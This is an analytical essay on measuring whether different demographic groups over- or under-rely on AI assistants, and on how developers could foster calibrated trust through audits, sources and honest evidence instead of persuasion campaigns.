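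The developers and students kept using the tool because of a job or a course, so these studies show what happens to people who continue. They provide little evidence about someone who tries a chatbot twice at home, gets a poor answer about her pension and stops using it.

### Errors that nobody notices

An error can lower trust only if the user finds out about it. Jones and colleagues tested this with models that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them more often than the always-right one, 48 percent of the time compared with 38 percent.

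Each person had only five conversations, and the researchers chose questions that people typically get wrong about half the time, so participants had little knowledge to check the answers against. That is a hard test, but it resembles asking about an unfamiliar disease or a tax rule. Ventura and colleagues likewise found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over 15 skin-lesion cases in which participants never saw the correct diagnoses.

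If people notice only half of the assistant's wrong answers, the share who quit falls from 10 to about 3 percent in group A and from 22 to about 6 percent in group B. More people keep an assistant that benefits them, but those who stay come to believe that it is right 90 percent of the time in group A and 85 percent in group B, when the true figures are 80 and 70. Anyone in group B whose threshold for relying on it is between 70 and 85 percent will now rely on it when she shouldn't.

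One group may trust an AI assistant less than another because it notices more of the assistant's mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of users in group A and 12 percent in group B get a wrong answer, and those who notice the error stop using the assistant. If group A catches every error and group B only half, group A loses 10 percent of its users and group B 6 percent, although group B gets worse answers. In the student survey about ChatGPT, people who reported a better understanding of language models trusted it less, as one would expect if knowledge helps people see its faults.

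### When distrust can correct itself

Mistaken distrust is most likely to fade among people who often use an assistant for tasks that soon show whether its answers were right, such as writing code, which either runs or fails. People whose employers require them to use an assistant also keep getting evidence during a bad week that might otherwise have made them stop using it. American women now use chatbots about as much as men, so if women underestimated the accuracy of answers they can check, that part of the gap in trust should shrink without a campaign. If a gap persisted among equally experienced users, it would suggest that the groups face different stakes, receive different service or distrust something other than the answers.

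Distrust can fall without personal use. Hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines fell quickly as people watched what happened to others who got vaccinated. An assistant's reputation could improve in the same way if its results were as visible, but they seldom are, because people talk more readily about a chatbot's absurd answers than its dull, correct ones.

*Do People Like Algorithms?* found that at least a third of people in the groups it surveyed clearly preferred either a human or a machine, and kept that preference after receiving brief information. Experience might change their minds where a paragraph of information did not, but only if they choose to have that experience.

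Using an assistant also teaches people nothing about some of the things they distrust, such as what the company does with their messages or whether their hospital's software ranks patients fairly. Young Americans use chatbots more than any other age group and are still the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Getting better answers from a chatbot can't show them whether they are right about that.

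Experience is least likely to correct distrust among people with less education or income who tried an early assistant, got poor answers and left. They are also the least likely to know if assistants have since improved for them. There is some evidence that older models served less educated users worse, so more of those users would have had a bad first experience. People with less education or income may also find it harder to check a medical or legal answer, and they have fewer professionals to ask.

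## How to measure appropriate reliance across groups

To find out whether a group's distrust of an assistant is mistaken, researchers have to compare how often its members follow the assistant's answers when they are right and when they are wrong. Most surveys don't record whether people followed an answer or whether it was right.

### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

A trust questionnaire measures an attitude, and its scores don't correspond to particular levels of accuracy in the assistant. If one group averages 3.2 out of five and another 3.6, either group could be better calibrated.

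Scores on general questionnaires also depend only weakly on how well a system performs. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw explained 6 to 7 percent of the variation in ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2 percent of the variation in scores on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system. People's general readiness to trust AI, which the researchers measured before introducing the system, predicted the questionnaire scores much better. A gap between two groups on such a questionnaire may therefore have little to do with the system they just used.

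Asking people how much they use AI, instead of how much they trust it, can also produce biased answers. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) measured even "actual system use" by self-report, and notes that people may under-report turning to AI for emotional support because of the stigma. If the stigma is stronger in one group, part of any gap in reported use will reflect how willing people are to admit using AI.

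The same question can also mean different things to different groups. Take the statement "I would feel safe relying on this assistant." One person may think about whether the answers are right, while someone with insecure immigration status may think about who will read her messages. Statisticians model a person's response to such an item as

x = τ + λη + ε,

where η is the person's trust, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, τ is the item's starting level and ε is noise. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if these relationships are the same in every group. Researchers test for it in steps. They check that the same items cluster together in each group, then that λ matches, then that τ matches. Only if τ matches can they safely compare the groups' average scores. Suppose τ on one of four items is 0.8 points lower in one group. That group's average over the four items will be 0.2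 points lower even if everybody trusts the assistant equally.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) ran these tests on a questionnaire about generative AI. The questionnaire passed for men and women, who did not differ significantly in trust. Across nationalities, λ matched but τ differed for some items, so the researchers had to let τ vary by country for those items. A questionnaire that works equally well for men and women may still fail across income or fluency levels. Passing also shows only that the questionnaire measures the same attitude in both groups, and that attitude may be equally wrong in both.

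### The judge-advisor design

Researchers can observe reliance directly with the judge-advisor design, which comes from the study of how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers asked participants for a decision before showing them the advice.

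The first answer matters because a person can agree with an AI without relying on it. Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Number of questions | Final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

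Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts, here 13 out of 20, or 65 percent. Under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that she rejects, here 12 out of 80, or 15 percent.

Six of the 13 errors she accepted were ones she had already made herself, so the AI didn't mislead her on those questions. For this reason, about half the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used measures that count only the cases where advice could have changed the result. On those measures, she gave up a right answer in 7 of the 14 cases where the AI's advice was wrong, and kept a wrong answer in 12 of the 30 cases where its advice was right.

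When the answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice, as in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021). The weight is the change in a person's answer divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 150, receives advice of 170 and settles on 160 has a weight of 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether moving toward the advice was wise.

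Judge-advisor experiments make people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which changes how they treat it. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this step reduced over-reliance. At home, people usually ask the assistant before they have worked out an answer, so these experiments probably understate how often people accept its errors.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

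High over-reliance isn't always a mistake. Someone may be right half the time alone, use an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, and be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. She should accept every answer, even though her over-reliance would then be 100 percent.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues deal with this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define her reliance level as

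γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her first answer).

The woman in the table disagreed with the AI on 44 questions and followed it on 25 of them, so her reliance level is 57 percent.

She ended with 75 right answers. If she had known who was right in every disagreement, she would have followed the AI 30 times and got 94. Someone who followed it only 25 times, but always when it was right, would have got 89. So of the 19 answers she lost, five are due to following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 14 are due to following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. In real data nobody could spot every error, so their benchmark is the best that anyone could do with the information available. They also measure losses by the value of each choice, so choosing badly between two almost equally good options adds almost nothing to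 the loss.

She followed the AI in 60 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 50 percent of those where it was wrong, so her judgement about when to follow it was barely better than chance. By relying on that judgement, she got five fewer answers right than the 80 she would have got by accepting every AI answer.

When Guo and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments, some of the conclusions changed. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this that always following it would have beaten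 the participants in every condition. If groups were compared on that task, those that questioned the AI least would mostly score best.

The right reliance level also depends on how much a group already knows. Suppose an AI is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and its errors are unrelated to people's own. If people in one group are right 60 percent of the time on their own, the AI is right in 73 percent of the cases where they disagree with it. For a group that is right 90 percent of the time, that figure falls to 31 percent. With nothing else to go on, the first group should always follow the AI in a disagreement and the second never should, so reliance of 100 percent in the first group and 0 percent in the second would be perfectly calibrated.

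Experts can also reject AI advice too often. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with ordinary online participants on decisions about tutoring. With three of the four kinds of AI suggestion, the tutors were more likely than the other participants to be wrong when the AI was right. They did no worse on those questions without AI suggestions, so the difference seems to come from how they treated the advice and not from a lack of knowledge. But this result covers only under-reliance, and the tutors may also have been better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

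### When the less trusting group judges better

Two groups can make opposite kinds of error. Suppose an assistant answers 80 percent of each group's questions correctly. People who reject an answer look elsewhere and are right half the time, whether or not the assistant was right. Group A accepts 90 percent of the assistant's right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, while group B accepts 70 percent of the right answers and 15 percent of the wrong ones. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions.

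| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 72 | 56 |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 12 | 3 |
| Accepts the answer (total) | 84 | 59 |
| Rejects the answer and ends up right | 8 | 20.5 |
| Right in the end (total) | 80 | 76.5 |

Group A relies on the assistant more and is right more often. A researcher who measured only reliance and accuracy would conclude that distrust lowers Group B's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

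But B is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it rejects too many answers. Its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differ by 55 percentage points, compared with 30 for A. Accepting everything would also make people right 80 percent of the time, so A gains nothing by rejecting answers.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, separates the two abilities. It assumes that right answers look more convincing on average than wrong ones, and that each person accepts answers that look convincing enough to pass their own cut-off. In its simplest version, the average gap in how convincing right and wrong answers look is 1.56 standard deviations for B and 1.03 for A. If B relaxed its cut-off until it accepted 90 percent of right answers, as A does, it would accept about 39 percent of wrong ones and be right 82 percent of the time, which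 is better than either group does now.

Which group is better off at present depends on what an accepted error costs. Count a right answer as worth 1 and let c be the extra cost of acting on a wrong answer from the assistant, beyond the cost of simply not being right. A's average result is 0.80 − 0.12c and B's is 0.765 − 0.03c, so B does better when

c > 0.035 / 0.09 ≈ 0.39.

An accepted error could easily do that much more harm. A tenant who rejects an assistant's answer and finds nothing better still knows she is unsure, so she may ask somebody before the deadline. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may stop looking.

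Some evidence suggests that AI answers have this effect on confidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people reasoning questions, showed some of them a language model's answer and let them revise. Compared with a control group, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and confidence by about 10. People were also surer of the answers they still had wrong, which does no harm in a quiz but does if they stake money on the answer.

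### Experiments that report results by group

Few reliance experiments report results by group, and those that do mostly compare men and women. Most find small differences or none.

The clearest difference is in the opposite direction from the surveys, in which women are warier of AI. For *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) recruited 147 men and 89 women online to estimate Dutch house prices. After 40 practice rounds, participants chose 30 times between making their own estimate and leaving it to an AI. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. Men left fewer estimates to the AI. They also made larger errors in the first part of the experiment, when everyone could see the AI's estimate before giving their own. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age and other recorded characteristics.

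Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so the men's lower reliance on the AI probably made them less accurate. But the study was about types of explanation, not gender. Röber and colleagues also did not vary the AI's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the women recognised that it was more accurate than they were or were readier to follow any AI, including a bad one. Nearly all the participants had a degree, so the result may not extend to people without one.

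Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found the same pattern of responses to AI advice in men and women. In their study, 377 Americans each looked at 160 photographs. For each photograph, they stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. The AI was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the participants' first judgements. Both men and women changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a judgement they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

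Other studies find little or no difference. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found that men were slightly less likely than women to ask for AI advice in an event-planning experiment. Among people who asked, the amount of advice they used was unrelated to gender, age or education. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), on choosing pension investments, describes its gender differences as "generally small and imprecise." In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), men whose use of AI was not subject to review followed its recommendations about 1 percentage point less than women did, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 7 points less to 5 points more.

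Sun and colleagues report the most complete figures. Some of their participants saw only the model's answer, and others also saw the model's confidence. The table shows percentages.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only: accuracy | 63.5 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| Answer only: confidence | 64.2 | 76.3 | 68.8 | 78.8 |
| Answer and model's confidence: accuracy | 60.6 | 69.6 | 64.1 | 70.1 |
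| Answer and model's confidence: confidence | 66.9 | 82.9 | 70.0 | 85.9 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that AI help might narrow gaps between men and women, because women who saw the model's confidence gained 9.1 points of accuracy and men gained 6.0. That difference is weak evidence, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and there was no such gap among people who saw only the answer. The women also started out less accurate than the men, so they had more room to improve. There is better evidence that women were less confident than men before seeing any advice, because that difference appears in every condition, including the control group.

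The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Colombatto and colleagues tested six characteristics, such as age and employment, against two outcomes. If none of the characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one of the 12 results had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The p-value for gender was 0.045. Researchers are also more likely to report a comparison between groups when it shows a difference.

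Many samples are too small to compare groups reliably. Of the 121 people who chose between AI advisors in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 75 were women, 43 were men, and only eight were 65 or older. If the share of AI answers that each person accepts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the true gap between men and women would have to be about 13 points for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* left gender minorities out of its comparison because its sample included only two.

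### Reliance in a conversation

Most of these measures were designed for an AI that gives a single right or wrong answer. An assistant may write five paragraphs, one of them wrong, and then answer a follow-up question. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user can accept one part of such a reply and reject another, and that early replies may influence the user in ways that can't be seen in any single decision. They suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text people keep, whether they check its sources, and what happens to these users afterwards.

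Colombatto and colleagues show how the first of these works and why it isn't enough. They measured how similar each participant's plan was to the AI's. Among plans written with advice, 53 percent were more than 80 percent similar to the AI's, compared with 5 percent of plans written without advice. High similarity could mean that the advice was good or that people copied it without thinking. To distinguish these, the researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice. Only 15 percent of plans written with advice included the missing step, compared with 30 percent of those written without. Participants chose whether to ask for advice, so those who asked may already have differed from those who didn't. Still, planting an omission or error is a practical way to measure over-reliance on a long answer.

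Ibrahim and colleagues also propose defining over-reliance as relying on a model and failing to achieve one's goal. This definition suits questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to change careers. But it treats bad luck as bad judgement, since a person who sensibly follows an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time will fail one time in ten. Outcomes are more informative when averaged over many people than when used to judge a single decision.

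### What an adequate study would involve

Education is a good place to start because low trust and evidence of worse service coincide best there. Researchers could ask whether people without a degree rely on an assistant too little.

Researchers should begin by collecting questions from both groups, worded as people would type them, on topics such as leases, symptoms and letters from the benefits office. Colombatto and colleagues gave everyone the same fixed prompt so that skill in writing prompts would not affect the results. That suited their purpose, but here it would remove one source of the differences in service between groups. For the same reason, some participants should hold a whole conversation with the assistant instead of judging a finished answer.

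Lawyers, doctors and benefits advisers would then score the answers separately for each group, because the quality of the answers can differ between groups even when the questions are identical. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found that leading models recommended lower salary targets to female job candidates than to male ones. A woman who rejects such a target would look under-reliant if researchers assumed that the advice was equally good for everyone. Scorers might also miss the problem if they see only the answer she received, so they also need the answer to the same question without the personal details.

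Each participant would judge some answers to questions from her own group and some to questions from the other group. If people without a degree accept fewer answers than graduates do for both sets of questions, the difference comes from the participants. If both groups accept fewer of the answers to non-graduates' questions, the difference probably comes from the answers.

For every question, the participant would give her own answer, see the assistant's, estimate the probability that it is right, and decide what to do. Researchers need both the estimate and the decision because neither reliably predicts the other. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and their probability estimates did not correspond consistently to their yes-or-no predictions.

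Researchers would also have to record how much a wrong answer would harm each participant in real life and whom they would otherwise ask, since these determine the participant's reliance threshold. In the experiment, researchers could pay everyone the same bonus for a right answer and deduct the same amount for a wrong one. The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, so these payments should give poor and rich participants roughly the same threshold, even if the money matters more to the poor ones. If a gap in acceptance between groups disappears under equal payments, that would suggest that different stakes explain the gap in ordinary use.

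The sample has to include people who don't use AI. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments relied on lay participants or online crowd workers, who may not resemble people who avoid AI. Researchers could reach non-users by post or telephone, or through libraries and advice centres, and offer help with the equipment.

The sample also has to be large. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap in acceptance requires about 400 people in each group. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants in total. Testing whether an intervention changes one group's reliance by 5 points more than the other's would take about 3,100 people. Where a group is small, researchers can recruit for balance, as *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) did with Black, White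 and other participants for a game played with an AI partner. They should name the groups and comparisons in advance, so that they don't present a difference between men and women as the main finding only because their other tests found nothing.

The number of questions also matters. If an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, a participant who gets 20 questions sees only four wrong answers, too few to estimate her over-reliance well. Adding extra wrong answers would help, but it would make the assistant less accurate than the one people use at home, and participants who noticed would be right to trust it less. Asking more questions, perhaps over several sessions, avoids this problem.

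Finally, the researchers would give a random half of each group feedback on every answer, including those they rejected, and then repeat the test with new questions. Suppose people without a degree initially estimate the assistant's accuracy at 60 percent when it is 78 percent for them. If feedback raises their estimate to about 78 percent and they accept more answers, much of their earlier reluctance came from underestimating its accuracy. If their estimate rises but they accept no more answers, they may have a higher threshold for accepting them or object to something other than accuracy, such as the company keeping their messages. If they had estimated 78 percent from the start, they would already have been calibrated.

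## What developers should try to change

If a careful study found that people without a degree reject too many of an assistant's correct answers, the developer would still have to decide how to respond. It could leave their distrust alone, try to raise their trust, improve the assistant and the checks on the company, or help people judge which answers to rely on, even if some of them end up trusting the assistant less.

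### Leaving distrust alone

One argument for doing nothing is that a company selling an assistant has an interest in concluding that its critics are wrong. If healthy distrust gives people time to learn about a technology, a campaign to speed up trust would take that time away.

Manzini and colleagues draw a distinction that also supports leaving people alone. Trust can be justified in the sense that a person has good reasons for it, or in the stronger sense that she would be wrong to withhold it, and they use only the weaker sense. In that sense, excellent evidence that an assistant explains leases well would justify a tenant's trust in it, but she could still reasonably ask a housing charity instead.

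The main objection is that people don't always correct mistaken beliefs on their own, especially if they have stopped using an assistant. Manzini and colleagues note that people who used an older version may underestimate what an updated one can do. If the developer says nothing, these people keep their outdated beliefs, which most harms those who have no charity to ask for help.

### Raising trust

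The best argument for raising trust is Manzini and colleagues' warning that refusing assistants that do serve users' interests could widen the gap between haves and have-nots, especially if assistants come to control access to health care or government benefits. They expect this distrust to cluster in groups such as older people and communities that earlier technologies disadvantaged. All six authors worked at Google, which sells an assistant, but they also warn that companies could misuse research on trust to make people trust assistants when they shouldn't.

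In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the main objection to trying to increase trust. Trust benefits the people who give it only if they place it well, though misplaced trust can be very valuable to those who exploit it. She also argues that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party decides whether to give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a person may be unable to will herself to trust someone without any evidence that they deserve it.

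A campaign aimed at a group that trusts too little on average will also reach members who are right to be cautious. Suppose an assistant is right 75 percent of the time and 100 people refuse to use it. Sixty of them need it to be right at least 50 percent of the time but believe it is right only 40 percent of the time, so they would benefit from using it. The other 40 need it to be right at least 80 percent of the time and believe it is right 70 percent of the time, so they are right to refuse.

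A campaign that raised everyone's estimate by 12 points would persuade all 100 people. If a right answer is worth 1, 60 of them would gain an average of 0.5 per question and the other 40 would lose an average of 0.25. Telling everyone the true figure would persuade only the 60 who would gain.

A campaign can also teach people a bad way of deciding which assistants to trust. Someone who trusts a good medical chatbot because of its advertising has judged that chatbot correctly, but the same habit will lead her to trust a badly made one that is advertised just as well.

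### Improving the assistant and the checks on it

O'Neill thinks public debate pays too much attention to whom people trust and too little to who deserves it, since many people can trust something that doesn't deserve it. For developers, this means improving the product before working on its reputation. If an assistant gives worse answers to people who write in English as a second language, improving those answers would help all of these users, even those who never hear about the improvement. Better software and stronger outside checks would also help patients whose hospitals use AI in their care without asking them.

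Even a highly capable assistant doesn't deserve trust if its aims don't fit the user's. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who treats her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for this.

They want developers to provide evidence at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers should study how people use the assistant and what happens to them, as well as testing the model's answers.
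- **Organisation.** Developers should make claims precise enough for someone to prove them wrong, and have teams independent of the builders test the models. Nobody can check a claim that an assistant "treats everyone fairly". An outsider could check a claim that it recommends emergency care in 95 percent of severe asthma cases, whatever the user's race.
- **Outside governance.** Regulators and auditors should check that the company's own monitoring is sound, and users should have some way to seek redress.

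The outside checks matter because the company's commercial aims compete with its promises. Manzini and colleagues cite the observation that a company can improve its reputation immediately by signing up to a set of principles, but often faces few consequences for breaking them.

But people may not notice that an institution has become more trustworthy. O'Neill observes that Britain and other countries spent decades strengthening accountability while trust generally fell in polls. The timing alone doesn't show that accountability was to blame, and she accepts that some institutions had behaved badly. In other cases, she thinks trust fell because the new systems gave the public no evidence it could use. Her example is medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but a short, honest account of the treatment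 might have earned more trust. A 200-page technical report on a language model could also leave the public without evidence it can use.

Simplifying the evidence can also mislead people. School league tables are easy to read, but O'Neill points out that some count passes in all subjects as equivalent, though few people think they are. Targets can distort the work they measure, as when staff focus on filling in a form instead of on the patient.

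### Helping people judge when to rely

In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill states the alternative to raising trust: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." This aim suits a group whose members differ, since it would help the 60 people in the example without harming the 40. It also fits how people already treat professionals. Someone can have little trust in bank managers in general but a lot in one of them, because she knows something about him.

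The objection is that this gives the user more work. A parent with a sick child and ten minutes to spare can't investigate a chatbot, and people with little education or weak English may find its errors hardest to spot. If a developer could make the assistant more accurate for them, teaching them to catch its mistakes would be a poor substitute. The aim is also worth pursuing only if developers can improve people's judgement, and experiments show that some popular measures don't.

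### What explanations and sources do

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows the percentage of the time that participants gave Theta's answer as their own.

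| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When shown an answer alone, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the study used questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both. When there were no sources, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of seven and for wrong answers at 5.51. Explanations therefore raise trust but, at least on these questions, do little to help people recognize when to withhold it.

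Sources did better. On their own, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants took the presence of sources as a sign of quality, and sources made people more confident even when Theta was wrong. The experiment used real, relevant links, which chatbots don't always provide.

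The best design also depends on how accurate the assistant is. With Theta right half the time, participants answered 52.6 percent of questions correctly when they had only sources and 47.7 percent when they had only explanations. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time, explanations would do better, at 72.1 percent to 69.2. People would probably treat a better assistant differently, so these last figures are only illustrative. They show how a developer could choose the wrong design by testing it on users the assistant serves well and then giving it to everyone.

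The main results average over all participants, so they can't show whether sources help some groups less than others. Sources seem likely to give less help to people who struggle to read the linked pages.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Still, a developer could point out contradictions in an assistant's answer.

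Ibrahim and colleagues describe evidence that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are right, so training on those ratings rewards confidence. They suggest changing the rewards so that models express uncertainty accurately. This would help both people who trust too much and people who trust too little, provided the model sounds sure when its answer is well supported.

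### Warnings and lessons

General warnings seem to have little effect. In their skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues varied what participants learned about the AI before they started. One group saw no examples of its predictions, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unsure ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

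Participants noticed this warning, but it did not reliably change their overall trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between the groups. It affected their ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, though not consistently. It did not matter whether the examples made the AI look good.

The cases people then saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how closely case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductions explained about 3 percent. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, because the AI's performance varied between sets of cases. The experiment recorded ratings of trust, so it can't show whether anyone would have relied on the AI differently.

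Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other measures, such as disclaimers and an extra click before an important step, to reduce over-reliance. Developers should be careful about applying these to everyone. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. If it makes all users more cautious, it will harm those who already reject too many right answers.

Lessons in using AI look more promising, but they may not help every group equally, as the short videos in the Chinese health-chatbot trial showed. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that lessons build on what people already know and include plain summaries of how well a system performs, since few users could interpret a score of 85 percent on a technical benchmark. They also warn that lessons will achieve less if the product encourages people to rely on it too much.

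Good teaching about AI assistants should lower some people's trust in them. In the student survey about ChatGPT, students who said they understood language models less well tended to trust it more. If that pattern holds more widely, a campaign to reassure the uninformed could do harm. A developer that wanted calibrated trust would spend money correcting its most enthusiastic users as well as its most doubtful ones.

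### The developer's conflict of interest

Developers generally earn more when people use their products more, so they have a reason to neglect those enthusiasts. They also hold evidence that outsiders can't examine, such as the private chats used in OpenAI's study of users' names.

An assistant that remembers a user's age, job or background could also tailor its reassurance to that user. In the Oakland experiment, Black doctors persuaded more Black men to accept useful tests than other doctors did, which suggests how much the messenger can matter. But a well-chosen messenger could also promote a useless product. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour can make people trust an unreliable machine. A developer could therefore raise a group's trust by giving the assistant a friendlier, more familiar voice, without making its answers more accurate.

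A company can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it measures accuracy for ten groups, finds that the assistant serves eight well and two badly, and advertises only the eight good results. Members of the other two groups see only good results and may reasonably, but wrongly, trust the assistant more.

But a developer that stays silent to avoid manipulating people can leave them misinformed. If it has good evidence that its assistant answers women's medical questions as accurately as men's, women who doubt this would benefit from hearing it, and outsiders may not have the data to tell them. People are also influenced even when the company stays silent, because they keep hearing about the assistant from advertisements and from news reports of its worst mistakes.

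The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason for developers to hand control of the evidence to outsiders than to stay silent. Independent auditors could choose the groups and questions, run the tests and publish every result. Manzini and colleagues think that good evidence can largely remove the need to trust a developer directly, if someone explains it well enough for the public to use. O'Neill warns against settling for "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", so the explanation has to come from the same evidence that the experts see.

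### What developers have promised

Developers have published some standards of their own. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the parts most relevant to trust. Models should be truthful about what they know and are uncertain about, do reliable work, and strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

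According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model can raise things the user may have overlooked, such as whether she will regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

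The same principle applies when a user tells ChatGPT that she doesn't trust it with her benefits letter and will ask her cousin. It could mention that it can usually explain such letters, but that she should check the deadline against the original. It should not keep pressing her or assume that she would want its help if she understood AI better.

Other guidance in the document is harder to apply. Mowshowitz describes several new pages that advise the model to adapt its answers to a person's history and circumstances without overgeneralising, and to do so silently or naturally where possible. That makes sense for remembering that someone is vegetarian, but a user would have no way to notice if the model gave her fewer caveats because it had inferred her age or education. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

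He contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A distrustful outsider can more easily check whether a model followed a specific rule than whether it has a good character.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave but doesn't cover the company's advertising. OpenAI could train a model to be honest about its uncertainty and still run ads that exaggerate what the model can do.

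### A test for any measure

Developers can tell whether a measure informs people or persuades them by asking whether it would also lower a group's trust if the assistant served that group badly.

Suppose members of a group believe an assistant is right 60 percent of the time. A right answer gains them 3 and a wrong one loses them 7, so their reliance threshold is 70 percent and they don't use the assistant. The table compares their average gain or loss per question under an advertisement that raises their estimate to 75 percent and under published test results that they believe.

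| | If the assistant is right 80% of the time for them | If it is right 45% of the time for them |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 (they refuse) | 0 (they refuse) |
| Advertisement | +1.0 (they rely) | −2.5 (they rely) |
| Published results | +1.0 (they rely) | 0 (they refuse) |

If the assistant is good, the advertisement and the test results do equally well, so a developer that looked only at that case might choose the advertisement because it is cheaper. But if the assistant is bad, the test results do better. On average, the advertisement does more harm than good unless there is at least a 71 percent chance that the assistant is good for this group.

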